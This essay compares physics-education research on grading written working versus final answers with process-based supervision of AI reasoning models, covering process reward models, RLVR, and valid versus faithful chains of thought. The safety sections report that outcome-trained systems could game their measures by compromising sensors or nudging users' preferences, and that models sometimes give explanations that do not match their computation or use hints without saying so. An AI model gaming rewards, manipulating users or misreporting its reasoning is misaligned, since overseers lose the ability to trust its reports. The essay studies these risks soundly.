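# Grading reasoning or grading answers: what physics education can tell us about process-based supervision of reasoning models

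## What does it mean to reward reasoning rather than answers?

Process-based supervision means training or overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) model by judging the steps of its reasoning, whether or not anyone also judges the final answer. The usual alternative is to check only the answer. Similarly, physics teachers who ask students to show their working must decide whether to give marks for the working, the answer or both.

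A physics exercise asks how far a stone falls from rest in 2 seconds, if air resistance is negligible and gravity accelerates it at g = 10 metres per second squared. For constant acceleration from rest, the distance after time t is d = ½gt², so the answer is 20 metres. Suppose three students hand in the work below. One teacher marks only the answer. Another gives one mark for recognising the type of motion, one for an equation that fits it and one for the answer.

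| Student | Written work | Answer only (out of 1) | By steps (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | d = gt = 10 × 2 = 20 m | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | Constant acceleration from rest, so d = ½gt² = ½ × 10 × 2 = 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 20 m | 1 | 1 |

The first teacher ranks Ben last, and the second ranks him first. Ben forgot to square the time but understood the method. Ana's equation gives the stone's speed, not the distance, and it yields the right number only because the fall lasts 2 seconds. Over 3 seconds her method would give 30, while the stone would fall 45 metres. Her solution is a flawed positive, meaning it has a correct final answer but at least one invalid step. Chloe may understand the problem perfectly or may have copied from Ana, and neither teacher can tell which from her page.

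Ben's two marks are partial credit, meaning marks for the correct parts of a solution that is not fully correct. The second teacher's list is a rubric, a set of criteria with the score that each one earns. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2021) write in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* that good rubrics often divide a problem into parts and describe how many points each level of mastery deserves. One rubric they discuss, by the physics education researcher Jennifer Docktor and colleagues, covers how well a student describes the problem, chooses principles, applies them to the specific case, does the mathematics and organises the reasoning. It has no separate category for a correct final answer.

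Some teachers explicitly ask for the reasoning. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) reproduces a physics exam that required students to name the principle they used, explain why it applied and set out their steps. Physics education researchers call this explication. One version of the instructions barred numbers from the explanation, so that students had to describe their approach rather than copy out their arithmetic.

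### How a reward trains a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers give it a problem and let it generate one or more attempts. A program or a second model then assigns each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the reasoning model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely.

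The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a simple form of the update. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward for that problem, from the attempt's reward and uses the difference to scale the change in each token's probability. Every token in the attempt becomes more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

The reward itself can take two forms. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

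R = 1 if the answer is correct, and R = 0 otherwise.

A process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. In its plainest form it is a sum,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the score of the first step and r_T that of the last. If a model had written Ana's solution, an outcome reward of 1 would make her wrong equation more likely along with her right answer. A process reward could give the equation nothing.

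Outcome-based rewards contributed a good deal to most current reasoning models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, usually of the final answer, as the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published models. Its training recipe gave a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For school mathematics problems, the checking program extracted the last number in the model's text and compared it with the reference answer. The quality of the working before that number did not affect the reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) call RLVR a core driver of progress in large reasoning models. RLVR is appealing because the check needs few resources and is hard to dispute on problems with a clear answer.

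Steps are harder to check than final answers because no simple program can tell whether a sentence of ordinary-language reasoning is correct. Developers therefore train a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores each step of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts PRMs with outcome reward models, which judge only final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early PRM. Human annotators were asked to find the first step with a major mistake in each solution. The PRM learned to predict labels that marked the steps before it as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This is stricter than a physics teacher's partial credit, which can reward sound work after a mistake.

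Developers also differ in how they combine the step scores. If they add up positive scores, a model could raise its total by writing more steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score.

### What teachers and developers want from the steps

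Teachers have conflicting reasons for grading. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) asked 43 graduate teaching assistants in physics what grading is for. Almost all said that it lets students learn from their mistakes, and about half said that it shows instructors what students find difficult. Some mentioned that institutions need grades or that grades motivate students. Educators call the first two purposes formative, and they call certifying students summative. A mark for the answer alone is of some use for certifying students but much less for diagnosing their difficulties. Ana's "20 m", for example, hides the misunderstanding that her teacher would want to find.

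Novices in physics tend to look for an equation that matches the quantities in the question and then plug in numbers, as Ana may have done. Experts first describe the situation and identify the principles that govern it. Students often value what earns marks, so Marshman and colleagues argued in 2021 that giving marks for showing reasoning can also give students a reason to work as experts do.

Developers who supervise steps hope first for more accurate models, although the earliest experiments disagreed on how much accuracy they gain. They expect step labels to help by showing where a long solution went wrong, which an outcome reward cannot do. Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "incorrect" label on a whole solution carries little information. Agrawal and colleagues note that outcome-only training also reinforces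 every token of a correct solution equally, including any useless or mistaken steps.

Another aim of process-based supervision is to keep AI systems understandable to people. An annotator has to understand a step to approve it, so this supervision tends to select for reasoning that people can follow. With outcome rewards, a model can settle on strategies that nobody understands, as long as they work. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that process-based supervision can require more expertise. For example, developers can optimise the layout of a computer chip by measuring its area and power consumption, but supervising the design process would take detailed knowledge of chip layout.

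Stuhlmüller and Byun make the broadest case for this aim in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay written for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into pieces they understand and supervise the work on each piece. At the other, developers tune the whole system until its results score well.

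Stuhlmüller and Byun begin their case for process-based supervision with tasks that have no results to score. Feedback on a thirty-year forecast or a national policy comes very late, if it comes at all, so training on results favours short-horizon skills such as keeping people engaged with videos. Yet people trust some work before they see how it turns out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun reason that if AI is to help with long-horizon questions, people will need the same kind of reason to trust it.

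The rest of the argument concerns safety. Any measure of results is a proxy for what people want, and it cannot fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. The two authors expect that, as systems become more capable, optimisation will eventually raise the measure in unintended ways, such as by compromising the sensors behind it. Supervising the process is meant to remove the incentive to do this. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which could increase its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to that action's reward.

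Stuhlmüller and Byun also want work on process-based systems to start early. They argue that tuning a whole system for a single metric almost always improves that metric but erodes the separate meaning of the parts, and they think developers will find it hard to go back. Their plan depends on solving what they call the fundamental problem, which is how to divide long tasks into short ones that make sense independently. They concede that structured systems lost to end-to-end training in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on the essay doubted that the people who maintain a process-based system would resist the pressure to tune it for results. The case seems weakest here, because it requires developers to forgo gains they can measure.

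Scoring the steps of a mathematics solution is a much more modest proposal. Mathematics problems of this kind have answer keys, which developers still use. Lightman and colleagues judged their PRM by how often the solution it ranked highest had the correct final answer. A wrong step also tends to lead to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of reward mostly agree. Uesato and colleagues expect them to differ more in other domains, where bad behaviour can help a system score well.

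The steps also differ in kind. In the systems that Stuhlmüller and Byun favour, the steps are separate components of the system. In their question-answering example, one network turns a question into search queries, another extracts relevant passages and a third summarises them, and people supervise each network. A PRM, by contrast, scores text from a single large network, and that text doesn't necessarily describe what happens inside the network.

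### Valid steps and faithful steps

A written solution is valid if each step is correct and follows from what comes before it, and faithful if the steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes the two properties and argues that validity better supports claims about reasoning ability.

A solution can contain an invalid step and still reach the right answer. In one problem that Uesato and colleagues used, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model they had trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the correct answer, 12. The statement about days is false, but it may still be a fair record of the computation,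 since the network may well have multiplied six by two. Ana's case is clearer. If she multiplied 10 by 2 because she believed d = gt, her written solution is invalid but entirely faithful to her reasoning.

How often flawed reasoning accompanies a correct answer depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared answers with reasoning on 500 competition-style mathematics problems and found very few mismatches, which it attributes to the difficulty of reaching a correct answer to such problems by invalid reasoning. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, models frequently chose correctly but supported the choice with a flawed critique.

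The opposite case, valid steps that are unfaithful, is harder to spot. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computation of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added two numbers. The network ran parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is valid, and a teacher would give the explanation full marks, but the network had computed the sum differently.

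Docktor and her colleague Kenneth Heller tell users of their rubric "to consider only what is written" and not to assume that missing or unclear reasoning was correct. Under this rule, Chloe earns nothing for her reasoning because she has shown none. But a grader who sees only the page can't tell whether Ben's tidy working describes how he thought or whether he composed it afterwards. His teacher could at least ask him, while a PRM receives only the problem and the written steps it scores.

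A grader can often check whether a written solution is valid by redoing the arithmetic, running a proof through a checker or repeating a search that the solution relies on. Testing whether it is faithful requires evidence beyond the written solution. Researchers can trace the network's computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did, or plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model uses it without saying so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that models frequently use hints this way. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that step scores should in principle encourage more faithful reasoning. They may be right, but a PRM trained on correctness labels rewards steps for looking correct, so any gain in faithfulness would be a side effect.

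## Do physics graders reward the reasoning they ask for?

Many physics instructors tell students to show their reasoning and then give a higher mark to a solution that leaves it out. Much of the evidence comes from a series of studies that began at the University of Minnesota around 2001 and continued at the University of Pittsburgh. In each study, the researchers asked people who grade physics to score the same two solutions to an exam problem. Both solutions have the right answer, but one contains a full explanation with two mistakes, while the other contains no explanation and no visible mistake.

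### The stone problem

A person whirls an 18-newton (N) stone on a string in a vertical circle with a radius of 0.65 metres. The person releases the stone when it is moving straight up, level with the centre of the circle, and wants it to reach 23 metres above the circle's lowest point. How hard must the person pull on the string as the stone passes the lowest point, a quarter-turn before release? Students may ignore air resistance and assume the hand stays still.

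The shortest solution compares the lowest point of the circle with the top of the flight. The string pulls at right angles to the stone's motion, so it does not change the stone's energy. All the kinetic energy at the lowest point therefore goes into raising the stone by H = 23 metres. If the stone has mass m and its speed at the lowest point is v,

½mv² = mgH, so v² = 2gH.

At that point the string must hold up the stone's weight, W = mg, and also supply the force mv²/R that keeps the stone on a circle of radius R. The pull is

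T = W + mv²/R = W(1 + 2H/R) = 18 × (1 + 46/0.65) ≈ 1292 N.

The detailed solution, which the researchers call D, includes a diagram, names the principles and justifies the result. In 2016 Marshman and colleagues wrote that it makes two mistakes, misreading the situation and misusing energy conservation, which led to the conclusion that the stone circles at constant speed. The stone actually slows down as it climbs to the release point. The misreading that would cancel this mistake is measuring the 23 metres from the release point instead of the lowest point.

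If a student measures the height correctly but assumes constant speed, they calculate the speed the stone needs to rise the remaining 22.35 metres after release and use it at the lowest point too. The pull comes out too small, at 18 × (1 + 44.7/0.65) ≈ 1256 N. If the student handles the speed correctly but measures the 23 metres from the release point, the stone must rise 23.65 metres from the lowest point, and the pull comes out too large, at 18 × (1 + 47.3/0.65) ≈ 1328 N. The two mistakes shift the answer in opposite directions by 36 N, twice the stone's weight, so a student who makes both still gets the correct answer of 1292 N.

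D is therefore a flawed positive, like Ana's solution to the falling-stone exercise, but it is harder to detect. A different fall time would have exposed Ana's mistake. D's two mistakes cancel for any weight, radius and height, so a teacher could not find them by changing the numbers and checking the answer again.

The bare solution, E, has three lines of working and no diagram or explanation. It starts from v² = 2gh and substitutes. If v means the speed at the lowest point and h the height above it, E is a short, correct solution. But the same equations appear in D with trivial changes, so a student could have written E while making both of D's mistakes, and a grader can't tell from the page whether that happened.

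Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2007) report in *Physics faculty beliefs and values* that they analysed several hundred final exam scripts and designed five solutions, including D and E, to reflect common features of the scripts. Physics faculty elsewhere judged the problem difficult but reasonable for an introductory course. In pilot interviews, many faculty members made mistakes on the problem, so the team sent it to later participants several days ahead.

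The interviewers had marked D's mistakes in boxes to save time, so the graders did not have to find them (Kuo, Heller and colleagues, 2001, *Instructors' Ideas about Problem Solving*). In ordinary grading, a busy grader who saw a correct final answer might well not look for them. One instructor said he would probably take off a point "if I spotted those mistakes".

### Which solution scored higher?

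In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 instructors, chosen at random from 107 in Minnesota who had recently taught introductory physics. The instructors worked at community colleges, private colleges, state universities and a research university. Each scored student solutions out of 10, as if they were test answers from students of their own who were familiar with their grading. Almost all said they told students to show their reasoning.

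Marshman and colleagues later gave the same solutions to the 43 new teaching assistants in Pittsburgh whom they also asked about the purpose of grading. Another 15 assistants scored the solutions at the start of the 2021 study, which tested whether training would change how they graded.

| Graders | D higher | E higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 instructors (test) | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| 43 teaching assistants (quiz) | 10 | 28 | 5 |
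| 15 later teaching assistants (quiz) | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The instructors split almost evenly. Their scores varied more from person to person than between types of institution, although Kuo and colleagues noticed that community college faculty leaned towards E. Only the 43 assistants clearly preferred E, and 65% of them scored it higher for a quiz. Their average scores were 8.3 for E and 7.1 for D, a statistically significant difference.

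The same 43 people also scored the solutions as homework. A smaller majority, 58%, still scored E higher. E's average fell to 7.1 and D's fell less, to 6.7, and the remaining difference was not significant. The 15 later assistants gave D the higher average even for a quiz, 7.9 against 7.1, although with so few graders that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all three groups, 47 of the 88 graders scored E, the bare solution, higher, and 29 scored D higher.

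### The burden of proof

Henderson and colleagues analysed the interviews with the six instructors from the research university in detail to find out why instructors disagreed. Five said they wanted to see reasoning because without it they could not tell how a student had approached the problem. One worried that the student who wrote solution E might be copying formulas from a book.

All six, however, wanted specific evidence of a misunderstanding before they took off marks. They found it in D but not in E. One instructor conceded that the meaning of v was unclear in E, but he could see how the equations might follow and found nothing wrong, so he felt obliged to give full credit.

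Five of the six instructors also read correct thinking into solutions that did not state it. One said that the writer of solution E had conservation of energy in mind, used it to find the speed and then recognised a circular motion problem, but E does not describe any of this thinking.

Four of the instructors expressed all of these views, which conflict when applied to solution E. Henderson and colleagues argue that the instructors resolved the conflict by deciding, usually without saying so, whether the student or the instructor carried the burden of proof. An instructor who puts the burden on the student gives marks only for correct knowledge and procedures that the solution shows, while one who accepts the burden takes marks away only for explicit evidence of incorrect knowledge or procedures.

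| Instructor | Score for D | Score for E | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | Student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | Instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | Instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Instructor |

The idea explains the scores for E well. Instructor 1 thought E might be perfect but gave it 4, because nothing in it showed the student knew what was going on. The others gave it at least 7. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 believed the student understood, but they took points off because they required students to show their reasoning. Kuo and colleagues describe these small penalties as a compromise, which instructors would accompany with a comment telling the student to explain more next time.

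The burden of proof is less useful for predicting which solution an instructor will prefer. Instructor 4 placed it on himself and still scored D three points higher, while Instructor 1 was the harshest grader of both solutions. The researchers also inferred each instructor's position from the same interviews in which the instructors justified their scores. With only six instructors, the burden of proof plausibly describes how they reasoned, but the study did not test whether it caused their scores.

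Chemistry instructors differ in a similar way. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) watched 29 of them grade real exam answers and distinguished literal graders, who assumed nothing beyond the written words, from inferential graders, who drew conclusions about what the student understood. This difference was related to the marks given by experienced instructors but not by novices.

Developers who label the steps of a model's solution also have to decide where to place the burden. Under the labelling scheme of Uesato and colleagues, for example, E would keep full credit, but D would lose credit from its first major mistake onwards. Such a scheme checks the steps a model writes but does not require any particular steps.

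### Noticing reasoning without giving marks for it

The teaching assistants noticed D's explanations, but most did not grade on them. Marshman and colleagues asked the 43 assistants to list the features of each solution and say which ones affected the score. About half mentioned features such as a diagram, a list of known quantities or a check of the answer, but fewer than a fifth graded on them. When the assistants scored D for a quiz, 26% considered whether it stated and justified its principles. Only 14% considered this when they scored E, which lacked the justification.

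The assistants treated mistakes very differently. More than 80% graded D on its physics, deducting points for misapplied principles, and about half deducted points for incorrect mathematics or similar errors. The researchers call this subtractive grading, in which a solution starts with full marks and loses some for each fault. About 30% of the assistants penalized E for missing explanations, but only about 10% gave weight to the explanations in D. Under this scheme, writing an explanation can lead to deductions and rarely earns points.

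*Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students* (Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues, 2016) compared assistants from the same group who preferred different solutions. In the quiz, 60% of those who graded D higher graded E on its lack of written explanation, compared with 18% of those who graded E higher. The shares who graded D on its physics were much closer, at 70% and 79% respectively. The assistants seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a solution should lose marks for lacking a written explanation.

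Of the 43 assistants, nine defended E in a quiz as adequate evidence of understanding, and another nine said that it was not. Six defended it by pointing to the stress or limited time of a quiz, and five because they thought physics problems should be solved concisely. For homework, nobody mentioned time and 17 complained of inadequate evidence. One assistant wrote that the student behind E might have gone wrong in the same way as D, but took off only one point for homework and, because time was short, nothing for a quiz.

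Yerushalmi and colleagues found that three of the assistants who scored E higher in the quiz had also called its evidence inadequate. These graders presumably gave more weight to a mistake they could see than to one they could only suspect.

Expectations may also depend on the subject. In *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading*, Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2017) also gave the 15 later assistants a detailed and a brief solution to a quantum mechanics problem. The assistants gave the detailed solution an average of 8.5 and the brief one 6.6. The difference was significant and larger than the one between their scores for D and E. Ten of the 15 said they graded the two subjects differently. Some thought that advanced students should demonstrate their understanding, or that quantum mechanics was complex enough to need more explanation. One assistant could solve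 the introductory problem in her head and assumed that introductory students could too.

That assumption is a plausible source of leniency, because a problem that is routine for a graduate student can be hard for a beginner. But the form of the question may matter as much as the subject. The quantum problem told students the conclusion, that an electron is equally likely to be in any of certain energy states, and asked them to show it, so a student could hardly earn marks for the answer alone. The mistakes marked in D would also have narrowed the gap in the introductory problem, whatever the graders thought about explanations.

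### Do experience and training change how assistants grade?

In a brief first attempt at training, Marshman and colleagues had the 43 assistants discuss their scores in groups of three and then as a class, where the instructor explained the drawbacks of grading only for correctness. Many groups still gave E 9 or 10, and others could not agree on a score. The researchers retested 18 of the assistants after a semester of teaching. Of these, 33% said that E lacked evidence of understanding in a quiz, compared with 21% of the full group at the start. Yet these 18 assistants' average quiz score for E rose from 7.7 to 8.3, while their average for D fell from 7.0 to 6.6.

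For the 2021 study, the researchers therefore designed a longer programme around a rubric. It gave 2 points for describing the problem, 2.5 for stating and justifying principles, 3 for applying them correctly, 1 for the mathematics and 1.5 for a reasonable answer, with extra credit for checking the answer. The 15 assistants spent three weeks of a semester-long course practising with the rubric and debating its merits. At the end of the course, they graded D and E again without the rubric. *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, 2017) had already reported the main results for the same 15 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

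| Average quiz score | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants before training, no rubric | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Assistants using the rubric | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Researchers using the rubric | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Assistants at the end of the course, no rubric | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The rubric lowered E's average score by a point while the assistants were using it, but the effect did not last. At the end of the course, six of the 15 assistants scored D higher, five scored E higher and four scored them equally. Only one had switched from preferring E to preferring D. The averages did not change significantly, although scores for E varied so widely that a test this small could have missed a moderate change.

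The assistants did not apply the rubric as its designers intended, even with it in front of them. Yerushalmi and colleagues report that 73% gave E credit for invoking useful principles and 60% for justifying them. Credit for invoking principles is defensible, since a student who writes v² = 2gh has arguably used energy conservation, but credit for justification is much harder to defend because E contains none. Marshman and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 with a second pair of solutions, to a problem about a roller coaster. The assistants consistently filled in reasoning that the students had left out.

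In written comments, 73% of the assistants said the rubric would encourage good problem-solving habits. But 53% found it inflexible or were uncomfortable taking marks off a correct answer, and 20% complained that it took more time. One assistant said in an interview that he gave full marks because he was sure the student had done the right thing. Another had usually written brief solutions as a student and felt able to understand what such students meant.

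The assistants' own education probably made these views hard to change. Several said that their teachers had seldom penalised them for leaving out their reasoning. Most of the 20 faculty members the researchers asked in the same department did not require assistants to use rubrics for homework or quizzes. One assistant did change their mind after meeting students who wrote down equations with no idea what they were doing.

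### Does the explained solution deserve more?

The researchers think D should score higher. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2004 that students who write out their reasoning practise the skills they need and let teachers diagnose their difficulties, and that a clear public argument is an essential part of science. They would give D credit for the parts it gets right and give E a low score because it offers no argument.

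The 2021 rubric weights its points according to this view. The researchers gave D 6.5 points and E 4.0, and the paper treats these scores as the expert standard. But 4.5 of the 10 points are for describing the problem and for stating and justifying principles, and E can earn none of them. The researchers also gave E only half of the 3 points for applying principles, although it has no visible mistake. With all 3, E would score 5.5, still below D. The ranking therefore reflects how much the researchers value explanation, and an assistant who disagreed with them was not necessarily grading badly.

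If a mark is meant to estimate how much physics a student understands, the case for scoring D above E is weak. Suppose E's writer reasoned either correctly or exactly as D's writer did. E's writer then understands the problem better in the first case and equally well in the second, so on average at least as well. This could be false only if some students reach E by a method that shows less understanding than D, such as copying formulas, as one instructor suspected. How often that happens is an empirical question that can't be settled by examining E, because the researchers constructed it from common features of exam scripts.

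The argument from incentives is stronger. A student who expects to lose marks for explaining has a reason to write less, even if each mark is a fair guess about understanding. A teacher who wants to see reasoning may then have to reward it directly. Henderson and colleagues add that students must know the criteria, see model solutions that meet them and have enough time in the exam to write an acceptable answer. Test instructions shown in slides from the American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT, 2016) state such criteria. They tell students to define their symbols, justify their mathematics and state their assumptions, and they offer credit only for a complete, clearly communicated solution.

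Under instructions like these, E omits something the test asked for and deserves to lose marks, even if the physics behind it is perfect. The assistants who excused E had a reasonable point if students had no such instructions or too little time to follow them.

These studies measured grading, not student learning, so they can't show whether different marks would have led students to explain more. Henderson and colleagues expect students to compare test scores with their classmates and conclude that explaining is dangerous, but testing that requires evidence on how students respond to marks. The graders were also scoring solutions in an exercise. Marshman and colleagues suspect that teaching assistants with many real scripts to grade and little control over the course may pay even more attention to correctness.

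## When is a correct answer enough, and when must the grader read the steps?

Many examiners have to mark the same paper in the same way, so exam boards write down when a correct answer is enough instead of leaving each grader to decide. AQA, one of the boards that set school-leaving exams in England, says in its *A-level Physics 7408/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2023) that a correct numerical answer usually earns full marks even without working. Its *Mark scheme* (2026) for that summer's AS-level paper has the same wording.

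Physics marking instructions from Scotland's exam board, SQA (2021), contain a similar rule. SQA also tells examiners to add up marks for what candidates demonstrate and not to deduct any for errors or omissions. Students therefore have to show that they have earned their marks, but a correct answer without working is normally enough to do so.

AQA makes exceptions, and students must show working if the question requires it or if incorrect physics can also produce the correct number. In the second case, the mark scheme includes a warning to examiners and specifies the credit, if any, for the incorrect approach. The whirling-stone problem would be a good candidate for such a warning because the two mistakes in solution D cancel.

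"Show that" questions need working because they print the answer. If a question asks students to show that a length is about 2.1 cm, AQA expects an answer with one more significant figure than the question gives. A student can copy 2.1 from the page but normally has to do the calculation to find the next digit.

If the answer is wrong, AQA's examiners look for correct substitutions and other sound working, which can still earn some of the marks.

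The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), an annual contest for pre-university students, divides its marks more finely. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes the 2025 theory exam, which had three problems worth 10 points each. Every problem had three or four parts, each with three to five sub-problems, and the official marking scheme broke the solutions into numbered lines. In one sub-problem, contestants read a speed from a graph and used it to calculate the mass of a galaxy's central bulge. The line for the final value was worth 0.1 points and allowed an error of 25% either way.

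### How does error carried forward work?

In a long calculation, one early slip can make every later number wrong. Under the "error carried forward" rule, examiners penalise the mistake once and credit later steps that follow correctly from it. AQA normally takes off one mark for an arithmetic error, including a number miscopied from the question. SQA gives marks for a "follow-on" part if the candidate correctly uses a wrong answer from an earlier part.

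For example, AQA's 2023 paper gave students a graph of a very fast car's speed against distance. They first read off a speed of 450 metres per second and used the car's mass, about 6,500 kg, to calculate its kinetic energy. They then used the slope of the graph, 0.0804 per second, to work towards the power of the force accelerating the car. Suppose a student misreads the speed as 400 but makes no other mistake.

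| Step | Correct value | Value after the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration = speed × slope | 36.2 m/s² | 32.2 m/s² |
| Force = mass × acceleration | 235,000 N | 209,000 N |
| Power = force × speed | 106 MW | 84 MW |

The student loses a mark for the misreading but can still earn the other mark for the kinetic energy if the result is consistent with 400 metres per second. All three values in the table are also wrong, but each follows correctly from the one before, so the student can still earn all three of AQA's method marks.

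The rule covers wrong numbers but not new mistakes in physics. For example, AQA tells examiners to reject a power calculated as if the car's speed were constant.

Without error carried forward, a student who slipped in the first of three dependent steps would lose three marks, but would lose only one for the same slip in the last step. Suppose a student does each step correctly 90% of the time. The student's values would match the answer key about 90% of the time at the first step, 81% at the second and 73% at the third, an average of 81%. With error carried forward, the average mark would be 90%, which is how often the student does a step correctly.

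### How much does a correct answer prove?

A correct answer is better evidence of valid reasoning on some questions than on others. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, and let g be the probability that a flawed solution still reaches the right answer, whether through guessing, copying or mistakes that cancel. Assume for now that valid solutions always give the right answer. A share p of all solutions is then both valid and correct, and a share (1 − p)g is flawed but correct. The probability that a solution with a correct answer is valid is

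P(valid given correct) = p / (p + (1 − p)g).

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 solutions are valid, so p = 0.3.

| Type of question | g | Flawed solutions with the right answer | P(valid given correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that is hard to reach by luck | 0.01 | 7 of 700 | 0.98 |
| Blind guess among four options | 0.25 | 175 of 700 | 0.63 |
| "Show that" question | 1 | 700 of 700 | 0.30 |

In the top row, an examiner who gives full marks for a bare answer will seldom reward a flawed solution, so reading the working would change few marks. In the bottom row, everyone can copy the answer from the question, so seeing it leaves the probability at 0.30 and the examiner has to mark the steps.

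The result also depends on p. A correct answer multiplies the odds that a solution is valid, p/(1 − p), by 1/g. If 90% of solutions are valid, a correct choice among four options comes from a valid solution 97% of the time. If only 2% are valid, a correct answer comes from a valid solution 67% of the time, even when g is 0.01. A correct answer alone is therefore least trustworthy on very hard problems, where a few lucky solutions can produce a large share of the correct answers.

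An answer can be hard to guess and still have a high g if mistakes tend to cancel, as they do in solution D. Examiners can sometimes lower g by choosing different numbers, such as another fall time in the problem that Ana solved. When a question asks for a set number of responses, AQA also discourages students from hedging by making each error cancel a correct response, a principle it calls "right + wrong = wrong".

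This calculation covers only what a grader can infer from an answer about the solution behind it. A teacher who wants students to practise explaining their reasoning has reason to mark the steps even when g is tiny.

### What do marks for steps add when most answers are wrong?

If nearly everyone gets a question wrong, marking only the answer gives nearly everyone zero. Marks for steps can still separate students who got partway from those who never started. *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring* (Masters, 1982) gives a standard way to analyse such marks.

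In Masters's partial credit model, a student has an ability θ, and each successive mark x on a question has a difficulty δₓ. The probability of scoring exactly x marks is

P(x) = exp[(θ − δ₁) + (θ − δ₂) + … + (θ − δₓ)] / D.

For a score of 0 the numerator is 1, and D is the sum of the numerators for all possible scores, so the probabilities add up to 1. A student whose ability θ equals δₓ is equally likely to score x marks or x − 1. A student whose θ is above δₓ is more likely to score x than x − 1.

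A question might have one fairly easy mark for setting up the problem (δ₁ = 0) and one hard mark for finishing it (δ₂ = 3). The model gives these probabilities for two students.

| Student | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (θ = −1) | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Stronger (θ = 1) | 24% | 67% | 9% |

If only a finished solution counts, both students almost always score zero. With partial credit, the stronger student earns something 76% of the time and the weaker one 27% of the time. Fisher information measures how precisely ability can be estimated from a score. By that measure, a test that counted only finished solutions would need about 14 times as many of these questions to match partial credit for the weaker student, and about 2.4 times as many for the stronger one. Developers face a related problem when they train a model on tasks it almost always fails, because nearly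 every attempt gets the same reward.

The model uses only the total for each question and assumes that students earn the marks in order. A flawed positive doesn't fit this assumption. Ana had no valid equation and earned her one mark for the answer, but the model would treat her like a student who recognised the type of motion and then stopped.

### How do tests of AI models handle this?

Researchers who test AI models on physics have to choose between the same rules. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) graded only final answers and was designed to keep g low. Its 50 unpublished research-level problems came from theoretical physicists, who were asked for solutions that were easy to verify but hard to guess. Many of the answers were formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so the problems supplied values for the quantities involved, along with some irrelevant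 ones, and asked for numbers. This also avoided using a second model as a judge, which could have made mistakes.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and other tools, got 98% of the answers right. Answers this hard to guess are strong evidence of sound calculations, although g also covers answers that a model has already seen. Chandra and colleagues know of no answer that was public when they ran the test, but they can't rule out leaks because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

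Chandra and colleagues compare their test with First Proof, a challenge that uses unpublished research problems in mathematics and has people assess the proofs. As with a "show that" question, the conclusion of a proof is usually known in advance, so graders have to judge the argument.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HIPHO*, tested 30 models on 13 physics Olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025. Seven of the exams came with official marking schemes, which the researchers used to grade steps. The score for each problem was

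problem score = max(answer score, step score).

Under the formula, a correct answer therefore earns full marks, and the steps matter only when the answer is wrong. This is close to AQA's usual rule for calculations, but the formula makes no exception for correct answers that can be reached through incorrect physics.

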